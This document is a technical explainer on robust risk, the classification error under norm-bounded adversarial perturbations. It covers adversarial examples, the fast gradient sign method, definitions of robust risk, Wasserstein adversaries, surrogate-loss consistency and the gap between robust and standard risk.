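# Robust risk: classification error under norm-bounded perturbations and its gap from standard error

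## Classification error, norms and adversarial examples

A classifier assigns a label to every input, such as "spam" or "not spam" to an email, or one of ten digits to a handwriting scan. The usual way to evaluate a classifier is to count its mistakes on ordinary inputs. Robust risk is a stricter measure, the probability of a mistake when an adversary may first move the input a small distance in whatever direction does the most harm. The two measures can differ enormously. Some networks with an error rate below 2% on handwritten digits drop to zero accuracy after changes that a person can hardly see.

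### Standard risk and the Bayes classifier

The data distribution D is a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where the input x is a list of d real numbers and y is one of k labels. For an image, the numbers are pixel intensities. A scan from MNIST, a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so it is a point in a 784-dimensional space. The same input can have more than one possible label. For example, a sloppy 4 can look exactly like a sloppy 9, and D then gives each label some probability for that x.

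A classifier f is a function from this space to the labels. It divides the space into regions, each with a label, and the decision boundary is where regions with different labels meet. The simplest case is a linear classifier with labels +1 and −1. It outputs the sign of a score w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of the coordinates of x, each multiplied by a weight. Its boundary is flat, a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in more. A neural network is also a function from the space to the labels, but it can divide the space into far more complicated regions. It labels every point, including the vast majority that look like television static and that D essentially never produces.

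The 0-1 loss charges 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its average over D is the standard risk:

R_0(f) = E[ 1{f(x) ≠ y} ] = P( f(x) ≠ y ).

D is unknown for data such as photographs or emails, so in practice people estimate R_0 by the error rate on a held-out test set. The 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere, so an optimiser can't use its gradient to reduce the error. People therefore train on a smooth substitute such as the cross-entropy loss, which penalises low confidence in the right label.

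The Bayes classifier outputs the most probable label at every x, and no classifier has a lower standard risk. A classifier that outputs label j at x errs there with probability 1 − P(y = j | x), which is smallest when j is the most probable label, and the standard risk R_0 is the average of these error probabilities over x. The risk of the Bayes classifier is called the Bayes risk and equals E[ 1 − max_j P(y = j | x) ]. It is zero only if the input determines the label.

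Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, one normally distributed around −1 and the other around +1, both with standard deviation 1. The Bayes classifier puts its boundary at 0. It misclassifies the 15.9% of points that fall on the wrong side, and neither more data nor a bigger model can reduce this error rate.

The proof depends on treating each x separately. An adversary who can move x to a neighbouring point breaks that independence, because the labels of the neighbours then matter too. Standard risk depends on those neighbours only if D produces them. A classifier could assign the wrong label to a thin region next to every image in the distribution and still have zero standard risk, provided those regions have probability zero.

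### Norms and perturbation balls

"A small distance" needs a yardstick. Write δ for the perturbation, the vector that the adversary adds to x. Three norms are in common use:

- ℓ1 adds up the sizes of the individual changes: ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|.
- ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean length: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²).
- ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change: ‖δ‖_∞ = max |δ_i|.

The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors with norm at most 1. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc of radius 1. The ℓ1 ball is a diamond inside that disc, with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The ℓ∞ ball is an upright square around the disc, with corners at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The vector (0.6, 0.6) has ℓ1 norm 1.2, ℓ2 norm about 0.85 and ℓ∞ norm 0.6, so it lies inside the square and the disc but outside the diamond.

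The unit balls of different norms look similar in the plane but differ greatly in high dimensions. A corner of the ℓ∞ unit ball lies at Euclidean distance √d from the centre, which is about 1.4 in the plane and 28 for an MNIST digit. A radius therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

The perturbation ball around x is the set of all points within distance ε of x in the chosen norm, and ε is the adversary's budget. For images the most common choice is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit image stores each intensity as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is divided by 255 to give a value between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change every pixel value at once, raising or lowering each independently by up to eight steps on the original scale, about 3% of the full range. A value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. A value of 3 can go no lower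 than 0, since attacks normally clip the result to the legal range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes.

This change is faint at each pixel, but the ball contains a huge number of images. An image from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. With 17 permitted values for each number, the ball can hold as many as 17^3072 distinct 8-bit images, a number with 3,780 digits. A classifier is robust to the adversary at that one photograph only if it labels all of them correctly.

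### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the study of this problem to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get an email past a linear spam filter while leaving the message readable. Biggio and Roli complain, with some justice, that later research on deep networks rediscovered much of this earlier work.

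Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the subject famous with a result about image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For a given image x and a wrong label l, they searched for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made a trained network output l, while keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. The search succeeded for every image and network they tried. They show pictures that AlexNet, then a leading classifier of photographs, labelled correctly before the change and "ostrich" after it. The average distortion over 64 such examples was about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

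The MNIST experiments show that the networks were vulnerable to particular perturbations rather than to any disturbance. One small network had a test error of 1.54%. Adversarial perturbations with an average distortion of 0.065 reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero, while random Gaussian noise with a distortion of 0.3, more than four times as large, made it misclassify only 4.3% of them. The harmful points are close to the original images but rare, so random sampling around an image almost never finds one. Their rarity also explains why good test accuracy did not reveal the problem. Many of the same perturbed images also caused errors in networks with a different design or in networks trained on entirely separate data, so the problem was not specific to one training run.

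Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that a linear score is enough to explain adversarial examples. Adding δ to the input changes the score w·x by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary can shift every coordinate by ε in the direction that matches the sign of its weight, so that all the changes to the score add up. If there are n coordinates and the weights have average magnitude m, the score moves by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. The dual norm generalises this calculation to other norm balls. Random noise changes the score much less because its effects on different coordinates have mixed signs and mostly cancel.

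For a network, the same idea gives a cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the training loss would respond to a change in each pixel and then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇_x L(θ, x, y) ),

where θ stands for the parameters of the network and L for its loss. One step with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the output of GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture that everyone remembers from this work, a panda that gets the label "gibbon".

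Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25. For a linear model, the sign step is the most damaging perturbation in the ball, so 99% is the exact worst-case error on those images. For a deep network, the step only approximates the worst case, so the error it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case error. A budget of 0.25 is far larger than 8/255, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

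Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a reason to measure perturbations in ℓ∞. An 8-bit image discards any detail finer than 1/255, so a classifier's prediction should not change when every pixel changes by less than that. This is a good argument for very small budgets, but it does not justify 8/255, which is eight times the smallest difference the file can record. Budgets of that size depend on the separate claim that people do not notice the change or do not care about it.

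### The worst case as a training objective

None of this shows that training malfunctioned. Ordinary training looks for parameters with a low average loss over D. As Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) point out in the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, that objective doesn't include an adversary. It would therefore be odd to expect ordinary training to protect against one.

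The obvious remedy is to put the adversary into the objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, did so in the form that has since become standard:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each pair (x, y) in the formula, the adversary picks the perturbation within budget that maximises the loss. The expectation averages these worst-case losses over D, and equals the robust risk when L is the 0-1 loss. The goal of training is to find the parameters that minimise this average. Attacks on a fixed network are attempts at the inner maximisation, and the fast gradient sign method is a crude one. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small sign steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

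Min-max problems of this type are much older than deep learning. Mądry and colleagues trace theirs to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s and to robust optimisation, which seeks solutions that hold up under the worst values of uncertain data. The idea had reached classification by the early 2000s. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved that a support vector machine, a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin between the classes, already solves such a problem when the training data are not separable. Its penalty on large weights, usually included to prevent overfitting, equals the harm that a bounded disturbance could do.

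In the result of Xu and colleagues, however, the disturbances to all the training points share one budget. They considered a separate full budget for every point too conservative, since it assumes the worst disturbance at every point at once. Robust risk makes that assumption, which is reasonable if a real opponent can tamper with each input as it arrives, but rather pessimistic as a model of natural noise.

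Robust risk also stops being useful when the perturbation budget is too large. Mądry and colleagues observe that an adversary who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. All perturbation balls then share a point, and a classifier can give that point only one label. The ball is also an imperfect model of what people fail to notice. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes many pixel values greatly but leaves the content the same. Mądry and colleagues treated the ℓ∞ ball as a workable stand-in for visual similarity and left better ones to later research.

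Their 2017 results illustrate the problem well, though they are out of date as a record of what networks can do. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their network had an accuracy of 98.8% on unperturbed digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they ran. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell from 87.3% to 45.8%. The adversary therefore added about 10 percentage points of error on MNIST and more than 41 on CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 budget was almost ten times smaller. The true increases may be larger, since a better attack could have found more errors.

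The added error evidently depends on more than the size of the budget. Some of it may come from a particular network, and a better network would avoid it. Some may come from the data, as the Bayes risk does. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, study this second possibility by asking how much error an adversary adds that no algorithm can remove. How much error do small worst-case changes add, and does the amount depend on the classifier, the distribution, or the norm that defines the shape of the ball?

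## How robust risk is defined

Researchers have defined error in several ways, which give different numbers for how much error an adversary adds to the same classifier. The most common definition compares the classifier's label for the perturbed input with the true label of the original input.

### The formula

Fix a classifier f, a norm and a budget ε. Draw a pair (x, y) from D, and write B_ε(x) for the perturbation ball around x. If the adversary moves the input to a point x′ in the ball, the 0-1 loss is 1{ f(x′) ≠ y }. The most harm the adversary can do at this input is therefore

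sup over x′ in B_ε(x) of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y }.

The supremum of a set of numbers is the smallest number that none of them exceeds. Here the only possible values are 0 and 1, so the supremum is 1 if the ball contains at least one wrongly labelled point and 0 otherwise. Robust risk is the average of this worst-case loss over D:

R_ε(f) = E[ sup over x′ in B_ε(x) of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ].

When ε = 0, the ball contains only x, so the formula reduces to standard risk. For any larger ε, R_ε(f) is at least R_0(f), because the ball still contains x.

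The formula describes a game in which the classifier is fixed first, a pair (x, y) is then drawn at random, and the adversary moves last. Frank (2024), in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, states that this adversary knows the classifier and the label of each data point. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, add that definitions of this kind only require a harmful point to exist, even if no practical computation could find it. R_ε(f) is therefore an upper limit on the error that any attacker with this budget can cause, and a real attacker with less knowledge or computing power may cause less.

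An attacker who can only query a classifier can sometimes still learn its whole rule. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 exactly when certain bits of an n-bit input are all 1. Diochnos and colleagues point out that an attacker can identify those bits with n queries, by submitting each input that contains a single 0 and checking whether the classifier outputs 0.

The supremum is inside the expectation because the adversary chooses x′ after seeing x and y. If it were outside, it would describe a weaker adversary who must pick one perturbation δ in advance and add it to every input. Suppose X is uniform on [0, 1], the true label is 1 when x ≥ 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the classifier predicts every label correctly, and ε = 0.2. Adding 0.2 to every input moves those between 0.3 and 0.5 across the boundary, so the error is 0.2, and no other allowed shift causes a larger error. An adversary who sees each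 input first can move those between 0.3 and 0.5 up and those between 0.5 and 0.7 down, for an error of 0.4.

The supremum also doesn't depend on how rare the harmful points are. Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019), in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, replace it with an average over random perturbations. In the example, a uniformly random shift of at most 0.2 in either direction causes an error of 0.1, a quarter of what the adversary achieves. They intend their measure for cases such as medical scanners that add random noise. There, they would prefer a network that withstands 95% of random perturbations overall to one that resists every perturbation on 80% of scans but often fails under random noise on the other 20%. They offer their measure as a complement to the worst-case one.

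### Which label the prediction must match

Suppose for now that the true label is a function c(x) of the input. A perturbed input x′ then has a predicted label f(x′), and Diochnos and colleagues found that the literature compared this prediction with three different things:

- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ f(x), so that the classifier changes its answer.
- Corrupted instance: the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x), so that the answer differs from the true label of the original input.
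- Error region: the attack succeeds if f(x′) ≠ c(x′), so that the answer differs from the true label of the perturbed input.

In each case, the risk is the probability that the ball around x contains a point x′ that meets the condition. How far these risks can diverge is clear from an example with the same uniform distribution on [0, 1], true threshold of 0.5 and budget of 0.2, but a classifier that outputs 1 only from 0.8 upwards.

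The classifier mislabels inputs between 0.5 and 0.8, so its standard risk is 0.3. Its answer can be changed on inputs within 0.2 of its threshold, between 0.6 and 1.0, so its prediction-change risk is 0.4. The corrupted-instance risk is 0.5. Inputs below 0.5 are safe because the adversary can't move them as far as 0.8, but every input from 0.5 up to 1.0 has true label 1 and either is already below 0.8 or can be moved there. The error region is the mislabeled interval from 0.5 to 0.8. The adversary can reach it from anywhere between 0.3 and 1.0, so the error-region risk is 0.7.

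| Quantity | Condition for an error | Classifier with threshold 0.8 | True labelling, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard risk | f(x) ≠ c(x) | 0.3 | 0 |
| Prediction-change risk | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Corrupted-instance risk | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Error-region risk | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | 0.7 | 0 |

The last column is more troubling because the definitions give different risks for a classifier that reproduces the true labelling. Its error-region risk is 0, because it labels every input correctly, perturbed or not. Its corrupted-instance risk is 0.4, because that definition compares the label of the perturbed input with the true label of the original. For example, an input at 0.45 that moves to 0.55 gets the label 1 while its original label was 0, so it counts as an error even though 1 is the true label at 0.55.

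Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier mislabels the perturbed input x′. The other definitions agree with it only under extra assumptions. Corrupted-instance risk equals error-region risk if no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Prediction-change risk equals both if the classifier is also right on all unperturbed inputs. Both assumptions are plausible for images that look the same to a person, but neither holds in general.

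Their comparison on bit strings shows that a classifier can seem far more robust when the definition counts only changes in its prediction. Inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits, and both the truth and the classifier are rules of the form "output 1 if all of these bits are 1". Robustness is the average number of bits that an attacker must flip. If the classifier checks 100 bits, their formula gives a prediction-change robustness of about 50 flips, because about half of those bits are 0 in a random string and all of them must become 1. If the true rule checks only 5 bits, the error-region robustness is at most 6 flips, because the attacker can make the true label 1 by setting those 5 bits to 1, and the classifier almost always still outputs 0.

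Prediction-change risk doesn't measure whether predictions are correct, which is a more basic defect in a measure of performance. A classifier that gives every input the same label has a prediction-change risk of 0 for every budget, however often it is wrong, because its prediction never changes. This is partly why Wang and colleagues reject the definition for their own measure. The definition is still useful for questions about a single input whose true label is unknown.

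Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, start from a different complaint. If x and x + δ really belong to different classes, they argue, then δ is not adversarial and nobody should penalise a classifier for changing its answer. Their definition adds a base classifier g, which for images is the human visual system. A perturbation δ of norm at most ε counts as adversarial only if

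f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x).

The first condition excludes inputs that f already gets wrong, since those are ordinary errors, so the resulting quantity is comparable to a classifier's gap rather than to its robust risk. When g is the true labelling, the classifier with threshold 0.8 scores 0.2 in the example, because the adversary can fool it only on inputs between 0.8 and 1.0. The true labelling scores 0.

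Suggala and colleagues wanted a definition of adversarial risk under which accuracy and robustness do not conflict. They proved that if g is a Bayes classifier, every classifier that minimises standard risk plus any non-negative multiple of their adversarial risk is also a Bayes classifier. For the 0-1 loss, this follows almost directly from the definition. The adversary may only move to points where g keeps its label, so g never fails under attack and minimises both terms. They also proved that the usual definition gives the same result if the Bayes classifier assigns a constant label in the ball around almost every input. Without this condition, a large enough weight on the adversarial term produces classifiers that are not Bayes classifiers.

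### Why robust risk uses the original label

R_ε(f), as defined above, is the corrupted-instance risk, with y in place of c(x). The main reason for this choice is that computing it requires only f and the labels already in the dataset. A test set has no labels for the points around each original input, so Wang and colleagues think researchers usually cannot measure error-region risk. The definition of Suggala and colleagues has the same problem, because it requires the value of g at every perturbed input.

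R_ε(f) also applies to inputs that can have more than one label, such as the sloppy 4 that looks like a 9. No function c exists for such inputs, but R_ε(f) uses only the label y that came with x. Unlike prediction-change risk, it reduces to standard risk at ε = 0. It is also the 0-1 version of the min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues used for training.

The definition assumes that y remains the correct label throughout B_ε(x). This is reasonable when the label describes the object behind the input. A spam email is still spam after the sender swaps a few words, and a defender wants the filter to flag it. The assumption is doubtful when the label describes the perturbed input itself, as in the example with the threshold at 0.5. If small perturbations can change the true label, R_ε(f) counts some correct answers as errors. For real images, whether they can change it depends on the norm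 and the budget.

Even the Bayes classifier can therefore have positive robust risk. Pydi and Jog (2022) observe in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that, for two classes, zero robust risk is possible only if the regions where the classes occur are at least 2ε apart. If two inputs from different classes are closer than that, their perturbation balls overlap, and the classifier must fail on at least one of the two inputs. The true labelling in the example has a robust risk of 0.4, all of it from inputs near 0.5, where the two classes touch.

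### Measurability and the edge of the ball

A formula with an expectation makes sense only if the event inside it has a probability, and probability theory does not assign one to every conceivable set of points. For two classes with labels 0 and 1, let A be the region that f labels 1 and Aᶜ its complement. The adversary can succeed on an input with label 0 exactly when the input lies in the ε-expansion of A, the union of all balls of radius ε around points of A. With A^⊕ε for this expansion, robust risk becomes

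R_ε(f) = P( y = 0 and x ∈ A^⊕ε ) + P( y = 1 and x ∈ (Aᶜ)^⊕ε ).

Standard probability theory works with Borel sets, which are built from open sets by complements and countable unions. A union of balls around uncountably many points may not be a Borel set. Pydi and Jog show that for every ε > 0 there is a Borel region A whose expansion is not Borel. The formula is then undefined, even though the classifier meets the usual measurability requirement. They say that neglecting such questions has led to incorrect proofs in some theoretical papers.

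The expansion of a Borel set is always an analytic set, meaning a continuous image of a Borel set, and every probability distribution extends to such sets in only one way. Robust risk is therefore well defined for every Borel region once the distribution is extended this way. In ordinary d-dimensional space, Pydi and Jog extend this result to every Lebesgue-measurable region, meaning any region with a well-defined volume. Their proof compares the set of points at distance at most ε from A with the set of points at distance strictly less than ε. The difference between the two is so full of holes that its volume is zero, and A^⊕ε lies between them, so it is also Lebesgue measurable.

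The perturbation ball is usually closed, meaning that it includes points at distance exactly ε. If a classifier outputs 1 for inputs of 0.8 and above and 0 otherwise, an adversary with a closed ball of radius 0.2 can move the input 0.6 to 0.8 and change the output. With an open ball, the adversary cannot reach 0.8. The inputs on which the two definitions disagree have zero volume, so the two risks are equal whenever both classes have probability densities. The risks can differ when the data lie on a grid, as digital images do. With ε = 8/255, a closed ball lets an 8-bit pixel change by up to eight steps, while an open ball allows only seven.

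### An adversary who shifts distributions

So far the adversary has moved one input at a time. Another kind of adversary could replace the whole distribution of each class with a nearby one, from which inputs are then drawn at random. Pydi and Jog proved in 2019 that both adversaries cause exactly the same risk if one measures "nearby" in the right way.

The right measure is the ∞-Wasserstein distance, written W_∞. Think of a distribution p as a pile of sand with total mass 1, and of q as another pile. W_∞(p, q) is at most ε if one can rearrange p into q without moving any grain farther than ε. To make this precise, one uses couplings, which are joint distributions of a pair (x, x′) in which x has distribution p and x′ has distribution q. Each coupling is a plan for moving the sand, and

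W_∞(p, q) = inf over couplings of ( the largest distance between x and x′ ),

where "largest" ignores events of probability zero. Let p_y be the distribution of inputs with label y. The theorem is then

R_ε(f) = sup of the standard risk of f when each p_y becomes some p′_y with W_∞(p_y, p′_y) ≤ ε,

with the frequencies of the labels unchanged.

The proof relies on the error depending only on the perturbed input x′ and the label y, not on the original input. In one direction, any rule that moves each input by at most ε turns p_y into a new distribution p′_y. The rule defines a coupling of p_y and p′_y in which nothing moves farther than ε, so p′_y is within the allowed distance and produces the same error.

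The other direction starts from any p′_y within distance ε of p_y. By the definition of the infimum, for every n there is a coupling of p_y and p′_y whose largest distance is below ε + 1/n. By Prokhorov's compactness theorem, a subsequence of these couplings converges to a coupling in which no distance exceeds ε. The conditional distribution of x′ given x in this limit is an allowed attack on single inputs, and it again produces the same error.

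In the 2019 theorem, the adversary can draw x′ at random, which avoids the measurability problem. In their 2022 paper, Pydi and Jog proved the equality for the formula with the supremum. They also showed that, for Borel regions, a deterministic rule for moving inputs achieves the maximum, so randomness does not help the adversary against a fixed classifier.

The true labelling on [0, 1] illustrates the theorem. Class 0 is uniform between 0 and 0.5, so shifting it up by 0.2 puts 40% of it above the threshold. Shifting class 1 down by 0.2 puts 40% of it below the threshold. The standard risk on the shifted data is therefore 0.4, the same as before.

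The choice of W_∞ is essential because the more familiar 1-Wasserstein distance limits the average movement instead of the largest, so an adversary can leave some inputs alone and move others farther. Pydi and Jog proved that such an adversary is at least as powerful for every classifier. In the example, an adversary allowed an average movement of 0.2 per class can move every input within about 0.447 of the threshold across it, which makes the error about 0.89, compared with 0.4 under W_∞. Guarantees against average-distance adversaries therefore also cover robust risk, but they may be far too pessimistic.

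### Surrogate losses

Robust training, like ordinary training, needs a substitute for the 0-1 loss, called a surrogate loss. With labels +1 and −1, people train a real-valued score s(x) whose sign is the predicted label. They then apply a continuous loss φ to the margin y·s(x), which is positive when the label is right. Two common choices are the hinge loss φ(m) = max(1 − m, 0) and the logistic loss φ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)). With φ as the loss, the quantity that min-max training minimises is the adversarial surrogate risk

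E[ sup over x′ in B_ε(x) of φ( y·s(x′) ) ].

Researchers minimize a surrogate risk in the hope that the robust risk will also be low. A loss is consistent if every sequence of scores that brings the surrogate risk toward its minimum also brings the 0-1 risk toward its minimum. Without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent exactly when it has a negative slope at zero, as hinge and logistic loss do. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) credits this result to Bartlett and colleagues.

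With an adversary, no convex loss is consistent for every distribution, as Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, proved. Frank writes out the counterexample and credits its distribution to them. Let both classes be equally common and uniform on the same ball of radius ε around the origin. The labels are coin tosses, so no classifier can have a robust risk below 1/2, and a classifier that always says +1 achieves it. Now take the scores

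s_n(x) = 1/n for x ≠ 0, and s_n(0) = −1/n.

Every input in the ball is within ε of the origin. The adversary can move each +1 input to the origin, where the classifier labels it −1, and the classifier already labels each −1 input +1 unless it sits exactly at the origin. The robust risk is therefore 1. The surrogate risk is φ(−1/n), which approaches φ(0) as n grows. Convexity implies that the average of φ(m) and φ(−m) is never below φ(0), so φ(0) is the lowest surrogate risk that any score can reach. Training can therefore bring the surrogate risk arbitrarily close to its minimum and still produce a classifier that is wrong on every input under attack.

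The failure comes from scores near zero. When both labels are equally likely, a score of zero is optimal for a convex loss φ, and the sign of a tiny score has almost no effect on φ. Without an adversary, the sign wouldn't affect the expected 0-1 loss either, since either prediction is wrong half the time. But if scores within one perturbation ball have different signs, an adversary can cause errors on both classes by moving each input to a point where the score has the wrong sign.

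Losses that avoid this problem must make indecision more expensive than commitment. Frank and Niles-Weed, in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023), found the exact condition: a loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions if and only if

inf over m of ½φ(m) + ½φ(−m) < φ(0).

Their proof uses ∞-Wasserstein balls to rewrite both risks point by point. The ramp loss min(1, max(1 − m/ρ, 0)) with ρ > 0 qualifies. It equals 1 at m = 0, but the average of its values at m = ρ and m = −ρ is only 1/2. A sigmoid shifted to the right also qualifies. Meunier and colleagues had proposed such shifted losses and shown that they satisfy calibration, a weaker, pointwise version of consistency, but could not complete the proof of consistency itself.

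Some of the earlier disagreement depended on how papers treat a score of exactly zero. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama showed in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues went further in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021), concluding that no continuous loss is consistent without assumptions about the distribution. Meunier and colleagues object that both papers count a score of zero as an error for either label. If all the data lie at one point, with labels +1 and −1 equally likely, a convex loss has a minimum at score zero. That score has risk 1 under this convention, although the best possible risk is 1/2. Convex losses would therefore fail even without an adversary, contrary to the classical theorem. The objection is convincing, and assigning a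 score of zero to one of the labels fixes the problem.

The distribution in the counterexample is extreme, and Frank determined which other distributions cause the same failure. A convex loss that is consistent without an adversary, such as the logistic loss, is adversarially consistent for a distribution with a density if and only if the optimal robust classifier is unique up to degeneracy. That is, for any two optimal robust classifiers, relabeling the points on which they disagree never raises the robust risk. The uniform ball violates this condition. "Always +1" and "always −1" are both optimal, but a classifier that assigns −1 only to the origin has twice their risk.

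For two equally common classes that are normally distributed on a line with the same variance, the condition holds exactly when ε is less than half the distance between the means. With means at −1 and +1, convex losses are therefore safe for ε below 1. At ε = 1, the adversary can make the two distributions coincide, so the classifier can do no better than guess at random. More generally, Frank reports that uniqueness holds exactly when some optimal attack leaves zero probability on points where both classes are equally likely. Convex losses are also safe when the classes are more than 2ε apart, whether or not the distributions have densities.

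That covers many reasonable cases, but not all. Frank cites a distribution with a unique Bayes classifier for which the condition fails at every positive budget, and describes general criteria for well-behaved distributions as an open problem. Consistency also concerns only the limit of perfect minimisation, over all possible scores and with the exact supremum. For losses that satisfy the condition of Frank and Niles-Weed, Frank proved that the excess robust risk is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk, which gives a guarantee even when minimisation is imperfect. For convex losses, the corresponding bound depends on the distribution.

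## Why robust risk is never below standard risk, and what the gap consists of

An adversary is always free to leave the input where it is, so robust risk can't be lower than standard risk. The proof takes one line. Every ball contains its own centre, so for every pair (x, y)

sup over x′ in B_ε(x) of 1{ f(x′) ≠ y } ≥ 1{ f(x) ≠ y },

and averaging both sides over D gives R_ε(f) ≥ R_0(f). Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state the inequality for two classes, but the proof works for any number of classes, any norm and any distribution.

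Robust risk also never falls as the budget grows, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. If a classifier uses at least two labels, its robust risk approaches 1, since a large enough ball around any input contains a point that the classifier labels incorrectly. A constant classifier gives every input the same label, so perturbations can't change its output and its robust risk equals its standard risk at every budget.

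The inequality carries over to the best achievable risks. Write R*_0 for the lowest standard risk of any classifier, which is the Bayes risk, and R*_ε for the lowest robust risk. For every f,

R*_0 ≤ R_0(f) ≤ R_ε(f),

so R*_0 is also at most the lowest value that R_ε(f) can take, which is R*_ε. With two equally common classes, R*_ε never exceeds 1/2, because a constant classifier already achieves 1/2.

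*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out that a constant classifier is optimal when the perturbation region is the whole input space. On strings of bits, a constant classifier can beat the true labelling even if the adversary may flip only one bit. If all strings are equally likely and the label is 1 when the number of 1s is odd, any single flip changes the true label, so the true labelling has a robust risk of 1, while a constant classifier has 1/2. No classifier does better, because the strings can be split into pairs that differ only in the first bit. The two strings in a pair have different labels and lie in each other's balls, so any classifier fails on at least one of them.

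R_ε(f) equals R_0(f) exactly when the adversary can turn a correct prediction into an error only with probability zero. This holds for constant classifiers and for classifiers whose decision boundary is more than ε away from all the data. It also holds for a classifier that is always wrong, since it has no correct predictions to change.

### Where the inequality fails

Whether robust risk can fall below standard risk depends on how robust risk is defined. Prediction-change risk can, because a constant classifier has a prediction-change risk of 0 however often it is wrong. The corresponding measure of robustness, the average perturbation needed to change the predicted label, is meaningless for a constant classifier, and *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) defines it only for non-constant classifiers.

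The inequality can also fail if the set of allowed perturbations excludes the original point. Take again inputs uniform on [0, 1], a true threshold of 0.5 and a classifier with threshold 0.8, whose standard risk is 0.3. Suppose a faulty sensor adds exactly 0.2 to every reading. The classifier now correctly labels inputs between 0.6 and 0.8, so the error falls to 0.1. The fast gradient sign method also moves each input by a fixed amount, so in principle an evaluator who tests only the moved points could record fewer errors than on the original data. The evaluator can avoid this by counting an error whenever the classifier mislabels either the original point or the moved one.

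In *It begins with a boundary*, Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023) found that the risk used in probabilistically robust learning can fall below standard risk. This risk counts an error at x only if more than a fraction p of random points in the ε-ball around x get the wrong label. Suppose half the data sit at −1 with label 0 and half at +1 with label 1, with ε = 0.5 and p = 10%, and a classifier is right everywhere except within 0.02 of each data point. It mislabels every input but only 4% of each ball, so its probabilistic risk is 0 and its standard risk is 1. Bungert and colleagues restore the inequality by also counting an error whenever the classifier mislabels x itself.

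### Three differences between robust and standard risk

"The gap between robust and standard risk" can mean several things, and papers do not always specify which. Let f_0 be a Bayes classifier and f_ε an optimal robust classifier, so that R_0(f_0) = R*_0 and R_ε(f_ε) = R*_ε.

- The gap of a classifier is R_ε(f) − R_0(f), the error that perturbations add to one fixed f.
- The gap between optima is R*_ε − R*_0, the rise in the lowest achievable error. It belongs to the distribution, the norm and the budget, and no choice of classifier can reduce it.
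- The cost in standard risk is R_0(f_ε) − R*_0, the extra error on unperturbed inputs that comes from using the optimal robust classifier instead of the Bayes classifier.

Adding and subtracting R_0(f_ε) connects them:

R*_ε − R*_0 = [ R_ε(f_ε) − R_0(f_ε) ] + [ R_0(f_ε) − R*_0 ].

The gap between optima equals the gap of the optimal robust classifier plus that classifier's excess standard risk over the Bayes classifier. Neither term can be negative, so the excess standard risk is never larger than the gap between optima. The gap between optima is never larger than the gap of the Bayes classifier, because R*_ε ≤ R_ε(f_0).

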